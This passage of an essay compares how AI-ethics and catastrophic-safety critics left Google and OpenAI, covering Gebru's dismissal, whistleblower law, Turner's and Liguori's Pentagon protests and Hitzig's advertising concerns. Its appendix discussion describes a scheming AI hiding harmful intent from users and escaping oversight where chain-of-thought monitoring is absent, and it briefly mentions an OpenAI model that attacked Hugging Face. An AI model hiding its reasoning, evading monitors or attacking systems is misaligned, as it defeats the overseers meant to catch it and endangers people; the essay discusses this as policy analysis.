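Outside Google, Gebru's supporters included people who had worked with her on bias. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said the firing "severely undermines Google's credibility" as a supporter of ethics research (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). In May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP (2021) jointly condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and the recruiter April Curley, and questioned whether they should keep accepting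 sponsorship from Google Research. Google needed groups like these to recruit the people it said it wanted to hire, so their objections were harder to ignore than a petition.

Some supporters thought the campaign focused too much on one eminent scientist. People of Color in Tech quoted one who wanted "a cross-class labor movement" that would also include Uber drivers, warehouse workers and content moderators. The Alphabet Workers Union, which more than 200 employees announced in January 2021, took a small step towards this by admitting contractors as well as staff. It belonged to the Communications Workers of America, a large American union, but lacked the formal recognition that would have obliged Google to bargain with it. When Google locked Mitchell's account, the union publicised her case but could not negotiate over it.

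The ethics camp also had a few research centres outside the companies, including the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, where Meredith Whittaker was faculty director. The institute quotes her prediction of "a clearer split" between research at places like hers and research inside technology companies, a split that Gebru soon widened.

### Gebru's own institute

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she lost her job. In the Associated Press's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she said she had known many large technology companies would blacklist her, and that working at the others would have been very difficult. She also wanted researchers to be able to stay in their communities instead of moving to California. One of DAIR's first projects, led by Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township, used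 satellite images to study the lasting effects of apartheid on South African neighbourhoods.

DAIR began with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names four funders: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. SiliconANGLE (2021) listed the Rockefeller Foundation instead of the Kapor Center, and reported that DAIR first operated as a project of another nonprofit, Code for Science and Society. In March 2022, the Rockefeller Foundation announced grants of nearly $200,000 to DAIR and $300,000 to Black in AI, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022).

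These funders are mostly old foundations that support civil rights and similar causes, and two of them have continued to fund DAIR. Ford Foundation's *General Support* records a grant of $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant of $800,000 over 22 months, starting in 2025.

Gebru was uneasy about depending on such donors. In an article for The Guardian, quoted by Tech Brew, she wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also control big philanthropy. She added that if she antagonised a funder, both she and her colleagues might lose their jobs. To reduce this risk, DAIR planned to earn some of its income from consulting.

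DAIR is a small institute, and the 24 people it lists include interns, affiliated academics and advisers. Four once worked at Google: Gebru, Alex Hanna, Dylan Baker and Nyalleng Moorosi, one of the first employees of Google's research laboratory in Africa. The list also includes Emily Bender, first author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, a former Amazon delivery driver, and the lead organiser of a group for people who do small online tasks through Amazon. Another DAIR researcher, Milagros Miceli, studied people who label data for AI systems. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Hanna described Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who did this work from complicated English instructions, although most spoke Arabic. DAIR's allies therefore include some of the workers the supporter quoted above wanted in the movement.

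### The "Right to Warn" letter and its lawyer

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and six withheld their names. The named signatories from OpenAI were Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo said that the current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

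The letter was more about employees' rights than about AI itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to accept four principles, each of which could have helped Gebru in 2020. Companies should not forbid criticism about risk, should support open criticism, and should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. If those channels failed, companies should not punish employees who went public.

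The signatories of the "right to warn" letter shared some of Gebru's concerns. The risks they listed ranged from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to extinction, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. Their 13 signatures are hard to compare with the 5,392 for Gebru, because anyone could sign her letter, while theirs depended on the signatories having worked inside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a famous AI researcher, also supported their letter.

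Kokotajlo and his colleagues also had a well-known lawyer, Harvard Law School professor Lawrence Lessig, who offered to represent Kokotajlo for free after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. Kokotajlo recommended him to others. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, five more than the week before. His main argument was that California treats vested stock options as wages, so an employer can't withhold them until a departing employee promises to keep quiet. He was prepared to sue or seek new legislation, but he said his clients still worried about what might happen to them if they spoke.

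The arrangement lasted beyond that summer. In April 2025 Lessig asked a federal court to let twelve former OpenAI employees take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit origins, as Fortune reported.

Gebru had also used lawyers in the earlier dispute over a colleague accused of harassment. In the email reproduced by Platformer, she wrote that she and another woman had hired "feminist lawyers who threatened to sue Google", and that Google backed off only then. She had to find those lawyers herself, when nobody outside the company knew about the case.

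### Donors and new employers

Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk comes from donors linked to effective altruism. People in this movement compare causes by how much good each extra dollar is likely to do. Many of them conclude that even slightly reducing the chance of extinction is worth a great deal, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

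Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AGI might arrive, which drew about a million visitors to its website. The project has also run about 35 exercises in which players act out an AI crisis. Manifund's *AI Futures Project* (2025) reports that the project received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year and $3.05 million from private donors. The total is more than DAIR had at its launch and over twice the value of the two grants DAIR received in 2025, but the two institutes are roughly similar in size.

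The difference in funding is much larger between the two fields. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Coefficient Giving gave the group, which researches trends in AI, $22.7 million in October 2026, about six times what DAIR started with. Donors concerned with catastrophic risk are also looking for new organisations to support. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of people in the movement, launched a fund for AI projects, arguing that they needed money that was "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Someone who left a company over catastrophic risk in 2026 had a better chance of finding a donor quickly than Gebru's colleagues had in 2021.

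Gebru's worry about rich donors also applies here, perhaps more directly. Much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested early in Anthropic. That doesn't show that he has influenced Kokotajlo's forecasts, but a critic of the AI companies who relies on his funding is not entirely independent of them.

Many of those who left went to other companies. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman followed him there and later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Others have worked on checking AI companies from outside. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI before any of them, founded METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Miles Brundage founded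 an institute that promotes independent audits.

A rival that promotes itself as careful has good reason to hire somewho accuses OpenAI of recklessness. No large company had built its reputation on avoiding the harms that "Stochastic Parrots" describes, although Margaret Mitchell found a job at Hugging Face, a smaller company that hosts openly available models. But joining a rival is a weak protest for someone who objects to the whole AI race. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he decided that neither was acting responsibly.

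### A letter that executives signed

The largest public statement by employees worried about catastrophic risk was the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, about six weeks before Coxon resigned. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July. The letter had 1,171 a day later, and Nolan put the total at more than 1,300.

The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

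*Pacing the Frontier* had signatures from company leaders, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Leike and Schulman, who had left OpenAI, signed as employees of their new companies. The 2020 signatories, by contrast, demanded an explanation from Google's head of AI research, among others. Signing in 2026 was probably much less risky, and because the letter asked the government to act, executives could sign it without changing anything at work.

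The letter also did not mention discrimination, surveillance or war. A few signatories took a broader view in their personal comments. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, warned against a race without assurances on "governance, safety or the technology serving the public interest".

### How often the two fields write together

The two groups had few supporters in common, possibly because researchers in their fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller measured this in December 2025. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. A language model then removed papers that used the terms but were about something else, which left 6,442.

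Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety terms as safety, papers with only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up their papers. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same group.

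In a small example, Ann, Ben and Cal study safety, and each has written a paper with each of the others, which makes three links. Dee, Eve and Fay study ethics. Dee has written with Eve, and Eve with Fay, which makes two more links. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together, which makes six. Homophily is the share of links that stay within a group, here five out of six, or 83 percent. For safety researchers alone it is three out of four, or 75 percent, and for ethics researchers two out of three, or 67 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because the link between Cal and Dee is counted in each group's total but only once in the overall total.

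The real results are close to these: 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. If the subject made no difference to who worked together, two groups of similar size would have an overall figure of about 50 percent. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels at random and found that chance was very unlikely to explain it.

But the example has no mixed authors. Suppose Gil uses both sets of terms and has written with Ann and Dee. There are now eight links, and only five connect authors in the same group, so homophily falls to 63 percent. In the real network, given the separate results for safety and ethics, the overall figure can reach 83.1 percent only if no link involves a mixed author. The calculation therefore seems to have left those links out or put each mixed author in one of the two groups. Either way, 83.1 percent describes the specialists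 better than the whole field, because 51 percent of its authors have used both sets of terms.

Another much-quoted result is weaker still. According to the study's summary, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. In the detailed results, the figure is for authors instead, and the best-connected 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes from safety to ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few people who write many papers with many colleagues will connect almost any two halves of such a network, so the result is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

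The ethics specialists were also only loosely connected to one another. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics specialists were within five links of each other, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs with one specialist from each field.

Sorting papers by keyword can also misclassify them. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper on regulating AGI by someone like Kokotajlo could count as ethics. Co-authorship also doesn't measure solidarity. Most of the thousands who signed the letter for Gebru had never written a paper with her, and Lessig defended Kokotajlo without being his co-author. The study supports the conclusion that specialists in the two fields mostly write with others in their own field, but it can't show whether the two groups would help each other in a dispute with an employer.

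### What the law protects

California law treats the two kinds of complaint differently. The Silenced No More Act of 2021 limits employers' use of contracts to keep workers quiet about discrimination and harassment. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Congress has considered a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Measure | Who may speak | About what | To whom | Status |
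|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced No More Act | employees in any industry in California | harassment, discrimination and other workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful | anyone | in force since January 2022 |
| SB 53 | employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes handling serious safety risks | dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | in force since January 2026 |
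| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | people who work on AI for private companies | breaches of law; "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security | managers and government bodies | not passed as of August 2026 |

If a contract had forbidden Gebru to repeat what she wrote about how Google treated women and Black employees, the Silenced No More Act would cover much of it. It would not cover the Stochastic Parrots paper, because training a large model on biased text is not unlawful workplace conduct. So the law protects people in the ethics group much less when they criticize AI than when they complain about how employees are treated. It also restricts only what a contract can forbid, so anyone fired for complaining has to rely on older laws against retaliation.

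The same law made OpenAI's exit agreements unequal in practice. A former employee in California who signed one would still have had the right to describe illegal discrimination at the company. Kokotajlo had no such right to describe his fear that OpenAI would be careless with AGI, because it did not concern anything illegal.

SB 53 partly fills that gap, but it sets a high threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also leaves out many people in the catastrophic-safety group. Coxon trained models, so his job probably didn't include handling safety risks, and he posted on X instead of writing to the attorney general. David Robinson's job was a much better fit, but he published an essay. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes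 lawful activity by the federal government, so employees who opposed Google's Pentagon contract could hardly have used it.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them on 20 August 2026.

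Sayidali and colleagues want stronger protection than any of the drafts provides, but they consider Grassley's bill the best so far because it would not require an employee to identify a broken law. They give the example of the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. Federal law already uses the "substantial and specific" test, but only for the government's own employees, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

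Present harms can also meet the test if they are dangerous enough. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A danger to children might well meet the bill's test, although she would still have to connect her dismissal with her warning. A biased hiring program probably would not meet it, because unfairness does not usually endanger public safety.

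### People who helped both groups

The few people known to have helped both groups cared mainly about the right to speak, so they did not have to decide whether discrimination or extinction mattered more. Lessig is the clearest example. According to Gazetteer SF, he had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents about Facebook's harm to society, before he represented the OpenAI employees. The former employees he later represented in court included Gretchen Krueger, who had left OpenAI partly over AI's effects on rights and inequality.

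Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of Gebru's, told NPR in December 2020 that Google was pushing out internal critics "over and over again". She had left Pinterest that year after accusing it of discrimination, and she later campaigned for the Silenced No More Act. She also published the *Tech Worker Handbook*, a free guide for employees considering speaking out on any subject. Her help to people who left over catastrophic safety was therefore indirect, and it is hard to know how many of them used the handbook.

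Senator Elizabeth Warren took up both causes in Congress. In December 2020 she was one of nine members who wrote to Google asking it to explain Gebru's departure. In August 2024 she and Representative Trahan wrote to Sam Altman and cited press reports of the OpenAI insiders' warning.

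## Departures that fit both groups

Alex Turner worked on advanced AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. He left in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, after a campaign that had begun as a protest against immigration enforcement. Gretchen Krueger also had mixed reasons for leaving OpenAI. Sofia Liguori's and Zoë Hitzig's disputes were about present harms, but both made arguments that the catastrophic-safety camp also makes. These four cases help test how firm the division between the groups is.

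### Turner's campaign inside Google

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, shot and killed at least two people. Turner discovered that Google sold cloud computing to the agencies involved, and he wanted the company to stop. In his July essay, Turner explains that he ruled out a petition because Google had already ignored a large one. He thought the company would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but would care about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly called one of the killings "absolutely shameful".

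Dean suggested that Turner email Sundar Pichai, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

Before then, a bigger dispute broke out when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits from its military contract, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and allow "all lawful use" of its models. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other customers. Turner thought "lawful" was a poor safeguard because surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Turner expected Google to do the same.

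Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when the ultimatum came. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, has warned about existential risk for years and is also the best-known campaigner against autonomous weapons. Turner asked him to seek a public statement from the association, and Russell agreed. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket", and the audience voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic. The organisers promised a formal poll of members, and Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. The poll never took place, and the association issued no statement. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, declined to make a public statement.

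Five months earlier, Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed an international appeal to prohibit certain uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner concluded that they would oppose such uses in general but not when that meant opposing the US government. His account is one-sided, and Russell had warned him that he might not have time to act before the Pentagon's deadline. But Google didn't sign for another two months, so lack of time explains only part of the silence.

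Turner had more success with his colleagues. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel and privately approached the people who reacted with a heart about a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed it. In March, Dean signed an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company.

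### The proposal and the contract

Turner brought to the lunch a 25-page proposal for contracts of this kind. It ruled out weapons that select targets without human control and the use of AI to profile people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on each contract. Google Cloud, which wanted the sales, would have two of its seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could still overrule it, so the scheme relied on the embarrassment of a yearly report that would tell all the company's AI staff when they had done so.

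Dean did not take up the idea of heading such a body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't get an answer for months.

On 27 April, the press reported that Google had signed. More than 600 employees, including Turner, had just asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Pentagon named Google on 1 May as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Turner's main complaint was that the ethical limits in Google's contract only stated what "should not" happen and were not binding. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay.

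Turner guessed that Dean had never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least one binding clause. This is weak evidence, since Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Dean could have pushed hard and still failed. Turner also acknowledged that Google had withdrawn from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its internal checks sometimes worked.

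Dean left Google in August 2026. In a note added to the essay, Turner wrote that by leaving, Dean had honoured a 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but he admitted that nothing public connected the departure with the Pentagon. The note also quoted a news report saying that Dean and three colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. The day Dean left, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind and became its chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) linked the upheaval to the problems named in its headline instead.

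### How a military contract could raise existential risk

Most of Turner's essay could have come from someone in the ethics camp. He discusses existential risk only in an appendix, where he argues that the contract increases it.

Before releasing a powerful AI system, a developer should be able to explain why it won't cause a catastrophe. Turner expects Google's explanation to depend heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An AI that wanted to harm people would hide this from its users, but its written reasoning might reveal it to a trained overseer. Classified systems run in secure military data centres that send nothing back to Google, so Google's specialists cannot read the reasoning. Turner assumes that the military has no specialists of its own. An AI plotting against people would have little supervision there, and it would have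 access to powerful officials.

The argument depends on such an AI existing, which is the main point on which the camps disagree. Turner also doesn't consider that an AI might have difficulty escaping from a data centre with no outside connection. He does hope the military will develop the necessary expertise, which would remove most of this danger.

The lack of supervision matters even to someone who finds scheming machines far-fetched, because if Google can't see what its model is doing in a military data centre, it can't see what officers are asking the model to do either. Turner pointed out that even Anthropic did not know what part, if any, its model Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. He never said whether he considered misuse by soldiers or a rogue AI the greater threat. But he wrote that when he was frightened, a phone reminder showing a picture of Alex Pretti,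 one of the people killed in January, kept him going. This suggests that his strongest motive was probably anger at an abuse of power that had already happened.

*Trust is not Governance*, an essay by Andreas Kirsch, reached a conclusion similar to Turner's about relying on well-meaning executives. Kirsch later told the BBC, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no power to veto those uses.

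### Sofia Liguori and the race to deploy agents

Liguori worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she learned more about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. According to Breese, the contract prevents the companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defence ministry had access to tools for detecting faces and tracking objects.

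When Liguori returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how it could work on "AI for good" without even mentioning Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in staff channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public.

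Her resignation letter objected to more than the contracts. She no longer believed the technology she was helping to build would benefit society overall. Biddle reported that she imagined a "fantasy world" in which AI cleaned up electricity grids and protected ecosystems, but thought racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would be "a net evil". Many people in the catastrophic-safety camp also want to end that race, but they mostly fear what agents might do against their makers' wishes. Liguori thinks AI is most dangerous when it works exactly as designed, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

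In the same interview, Liguori complained that companies were handing over the technology without safeguards and "giving away any monitoring power". Turner made almost the same complaint, but he wanted overseers to monitor the machine, whereas she was talking about monitoring its users. Kirsch, who also worried about superintelligence, publicly congratulated Liguori on her courage.

Google did not discuss either contract in detail when it replied to the BBC's report on Liguori and Kirsch. A spokesperson said that it followed "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and had safe channels for employees to raise concerns. The spokesperson did not address Kirsch's complaint about the missing veto. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to Turner's essay. Turner reports Google's position on immigration enforcement, which is that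 agents merely use cloud services available to any customer. He considers this irrelevant.

Liguori did obtain one concession from Google, over a clause in her contract that forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. When she broke that rule, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that employees objected partly because the clause could silence warnings about AI safety, and that Google would ease the terms for new staff. In early November, an executive told British employees that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. This assurance is weaker than the formal release OpenAI gave its former employees in 2024, but Liguori's protest about war still made it easier for DeepMind's staff to speak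 about extinction.

### Google in 2020 and 2026

Six years earlier, Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru. The company, its chief executive and the senior executive at the centre of the dispute were the same in both cases, so the comparison is closer than one between two companies.

| | Gebru, 2020 | Turner, 2026 | Liguori, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of dispute | research paper; treatment of women | Pentagon contract; immigration enforcement | Pentagon contract; Project Nimbus |
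| Pressure inside Google | conditions for staying; email to colleagues | petition; contract proposal; appeals to executives | letter to her team; posts in staff channels; joint petition |
| Managers' response | ended her employment within about a day | no decision on his proposal | refused a discussion; removed some posts |
| Dean's part | defended Google's decision | signed the brief for Anthropic; no visible effect on Google's deal | left Google before she resigned |
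| Exit | dismissal | resignation | resignation |

Dean did not publicly oppose any of Google's own decisions in either 2020 or 2026. His public criticism of Gebru's paper in 2020 appears inconsistent with his public support in 2026 for a cause important to Google's internal critics, but the brief he signed in 2026 opposed the Pentagon's treatment of another company. His tweets against autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans came close to opposing a Google decision. Signing the brief probably made his position among Google's executives awkward, as Turner acknowledged, but it was a much smaller step than the one Turner wanted him to take.

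Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he couldn't stay if Google signed. Gebru had made a similar conditional offer in 2020, and Google announced that it was accepting her resignation. Turner bet that the company would treat Dean differently because it could not easily replace him. When Dean did decide to leave, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him. That supports Turner's view that an employee's bargaining power depends mainly on being hard to replace. But Dean was leaving to start a company and, as far as outsiders know, had made no ethical demands, so his case is not a clean test of that view.

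Turner and Liguori campaigned for months and kept their jobs, but that doesn't mean Google had become more tolerant by 2026. Neither had given Google an ultimatum that it could treat as a resignation. Both opposed contracts negotiated elsewhere in the company, while Gebru was fighting her own managers over her own paper. Liguori also worked in London, under British employment law. She told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Because Turner and Liguori both chose to leave, their cases don't show whether Google would have treated Gebru better if she had been a man, or white, or had been writing about extinction.

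Turner's and Liguori's departures also do not fit a pattern that Platformer found in both Gebru's case and OpenAI's in 2024. In that pattern, a company sets up a team to study the harm its products might do, loses enthusiasm, and eventually dissolves the team when its members protest. Neither Turner nor Liguori belonged to a team responsible for military contracts. According to Turner, Google had an ethics review that sometimes worked and an executive, Dean, who could have stopped the Pentagon deal, but neither prevented it.

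The 2026 dispute may be better compared with 2018, when Google dropped a military drone contract after employees protested. Google also published AI principles that year ruling out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, Hassabis co-authored a post announcing that Google had removed those prohibitions, though he later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner's colleagues therefore had no written rule to invoke in 2026, and the government had just punished a company for refusing its terms. These two changes probably explain why the employees lost better than anything about the critics themselves.

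### Krueger and Hitzig at OpenAI

Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned from OpenAI on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes much of the statement she published on 22 May. She wrote that she shared their concerns and had "additional and overlapping concerns". She wanted better decision-making, accountability and documentation at OpenAI, more care in how it used its technology, and measures to limit effects on "inequality, rights, and the environment". Krueger gave these social effects about as much space as her other concerns, whereas Leike had mentioned social effects in passing.

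She also asked people not to misread these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". She did not say who she had in mind, but critics often call ethics research narrow and catastrophic-safety research speculative, so she may have been defending both.

In another post, Krueger wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics if they "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their power". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took this to mean that OpenAI was dividing its own ethics, safety and governance teams. Krueger may have meant that, but she wrote about "tech companies in general" and gave no example. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider. If companies encourage the division, they are not its only cause, since ethics and safety specialists also seldom write papers together.

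Hitzig's resignation in February 2026 is easier to classify. In *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, an essay for The New York Times syndicated by DT Next, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She did not object to advertising as such, but worried that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect.

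OpenAI had promised to label its adverts, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT said. Hitzig expected it to keep those promises at first, but feared that it would later break them under commercial pressure, as she said Facebook had abandoned its early promises about privacy and users' votes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* quotes an OpenAI executive predicting that users would soon be able to ask an advert questions directly, which could blur the line between advert and answer.

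Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted Hitzig's "real and imminent" subject with the vague crisis in Mrinank Sharma's letter of the same week. The contrast is reasonable for the two texts, but Hitzig had also guided some of OpenAI's early safety policies, and her remedies resemble Turner's more than it suggests. She wanted a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising, and suggested placing the data in a trust or cooperative legally obliged to serve its members. Turner called for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company could not quietly dissolve. Both had watched a company publish principles and no longer trusted it to keep them voluntarily.

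### How far the camps share these concerns

Military use is the clearest overlap between the two groups. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, whose work is mostly about building AGI, signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Anthropic, founded by people worried about catastrophic risk, lost government business over weapons and surveillance. René Mayrhofer left Google over its Pentagon deal, and Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reported that Caitlin Kalinowski had left OpenAI amid that company's own Pentagon deal. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on a forum popular with the catastrophic-safety camp, presented DeepMind's broken promise as a "cautionary tale".

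The camps might not accept the same contract, however. If the Pentagon hired trained overseers to read the AI's reasoning and shut it down at the first sign of deception, that would largely answer Turner's argument about existential risk, but it would not address Liguori's objection to a system that obediently helps to kill people. Turner's proposal would have permitted some military work, and he thought it was wrong to draw the line at refusing every classified contract. Liguori told Biddle that she opposed military work on moral grounds.

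They have disagreed about whom limits on surveillance should protect. Anthropic's limit covered Americans, and so did the petition Turner organised for Dean. Turner later regretted asking for so little, and his contract proposal asked for more protection for foreigners. A limit that covered only Americans would not have protected the Palestinians whose surveillance had led Liguori to protest. Bias researchers in the ethics camp have long asked which people a safeguard leaves out, and Turner came to ask the same question while trying to write a contract.

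The phrase "concentrated power" covers even more varied fears. Daniel Kokotajlo worried about a few people controlling AGI, while Hitzig worried that only those who could pay $200 a month would get the best AI tools. Krueger was concerned with who gets to decide the future. A wider choice of cheap chatbots would help with Hitzig's problem but do little about Kokotajlo's. An independent body with real authority over the companies could address both, even while the two camps disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction.

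## How the ethics camp received the catastrophic-safety departures

The day after Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google became news in May 2023, he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" on machines that might take control from people, as Korn reported. Some critics who had lost their jobs at Google over earlier warnings were unimpressed. Meredith Whittaker gave the fullest reply. She had organised employees against Project Maven, Google's contract to build image recognition for US military drones. She left in 2019 and says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to go.

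### Whittaker's answer to Hinton

Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker called his round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had sometimes been in the same room as Hinton at conferences, but never saw him at a rally or heard from him when Google hired a firm known for fighting unions. She argued that warnings from inside a company only work if the people who give them are safe, so anyone who kept quiet while Google punished its critics had tacitly endorsed the punishment. The Daily Dot reported that Hinton had not signed the open letters in which fellow experts called for a moratorium on the technology.

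Hinton thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Whittaker replied, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," but she believed employees had more power if they stayed and collectively refused to work. Google's history supports her only in part. Protests ended its work on Maven in 2018 but did not stop its Pentagon contract in 2026. Hinton's exit brought him a great deal of publicity but did not visibly change what Google built.

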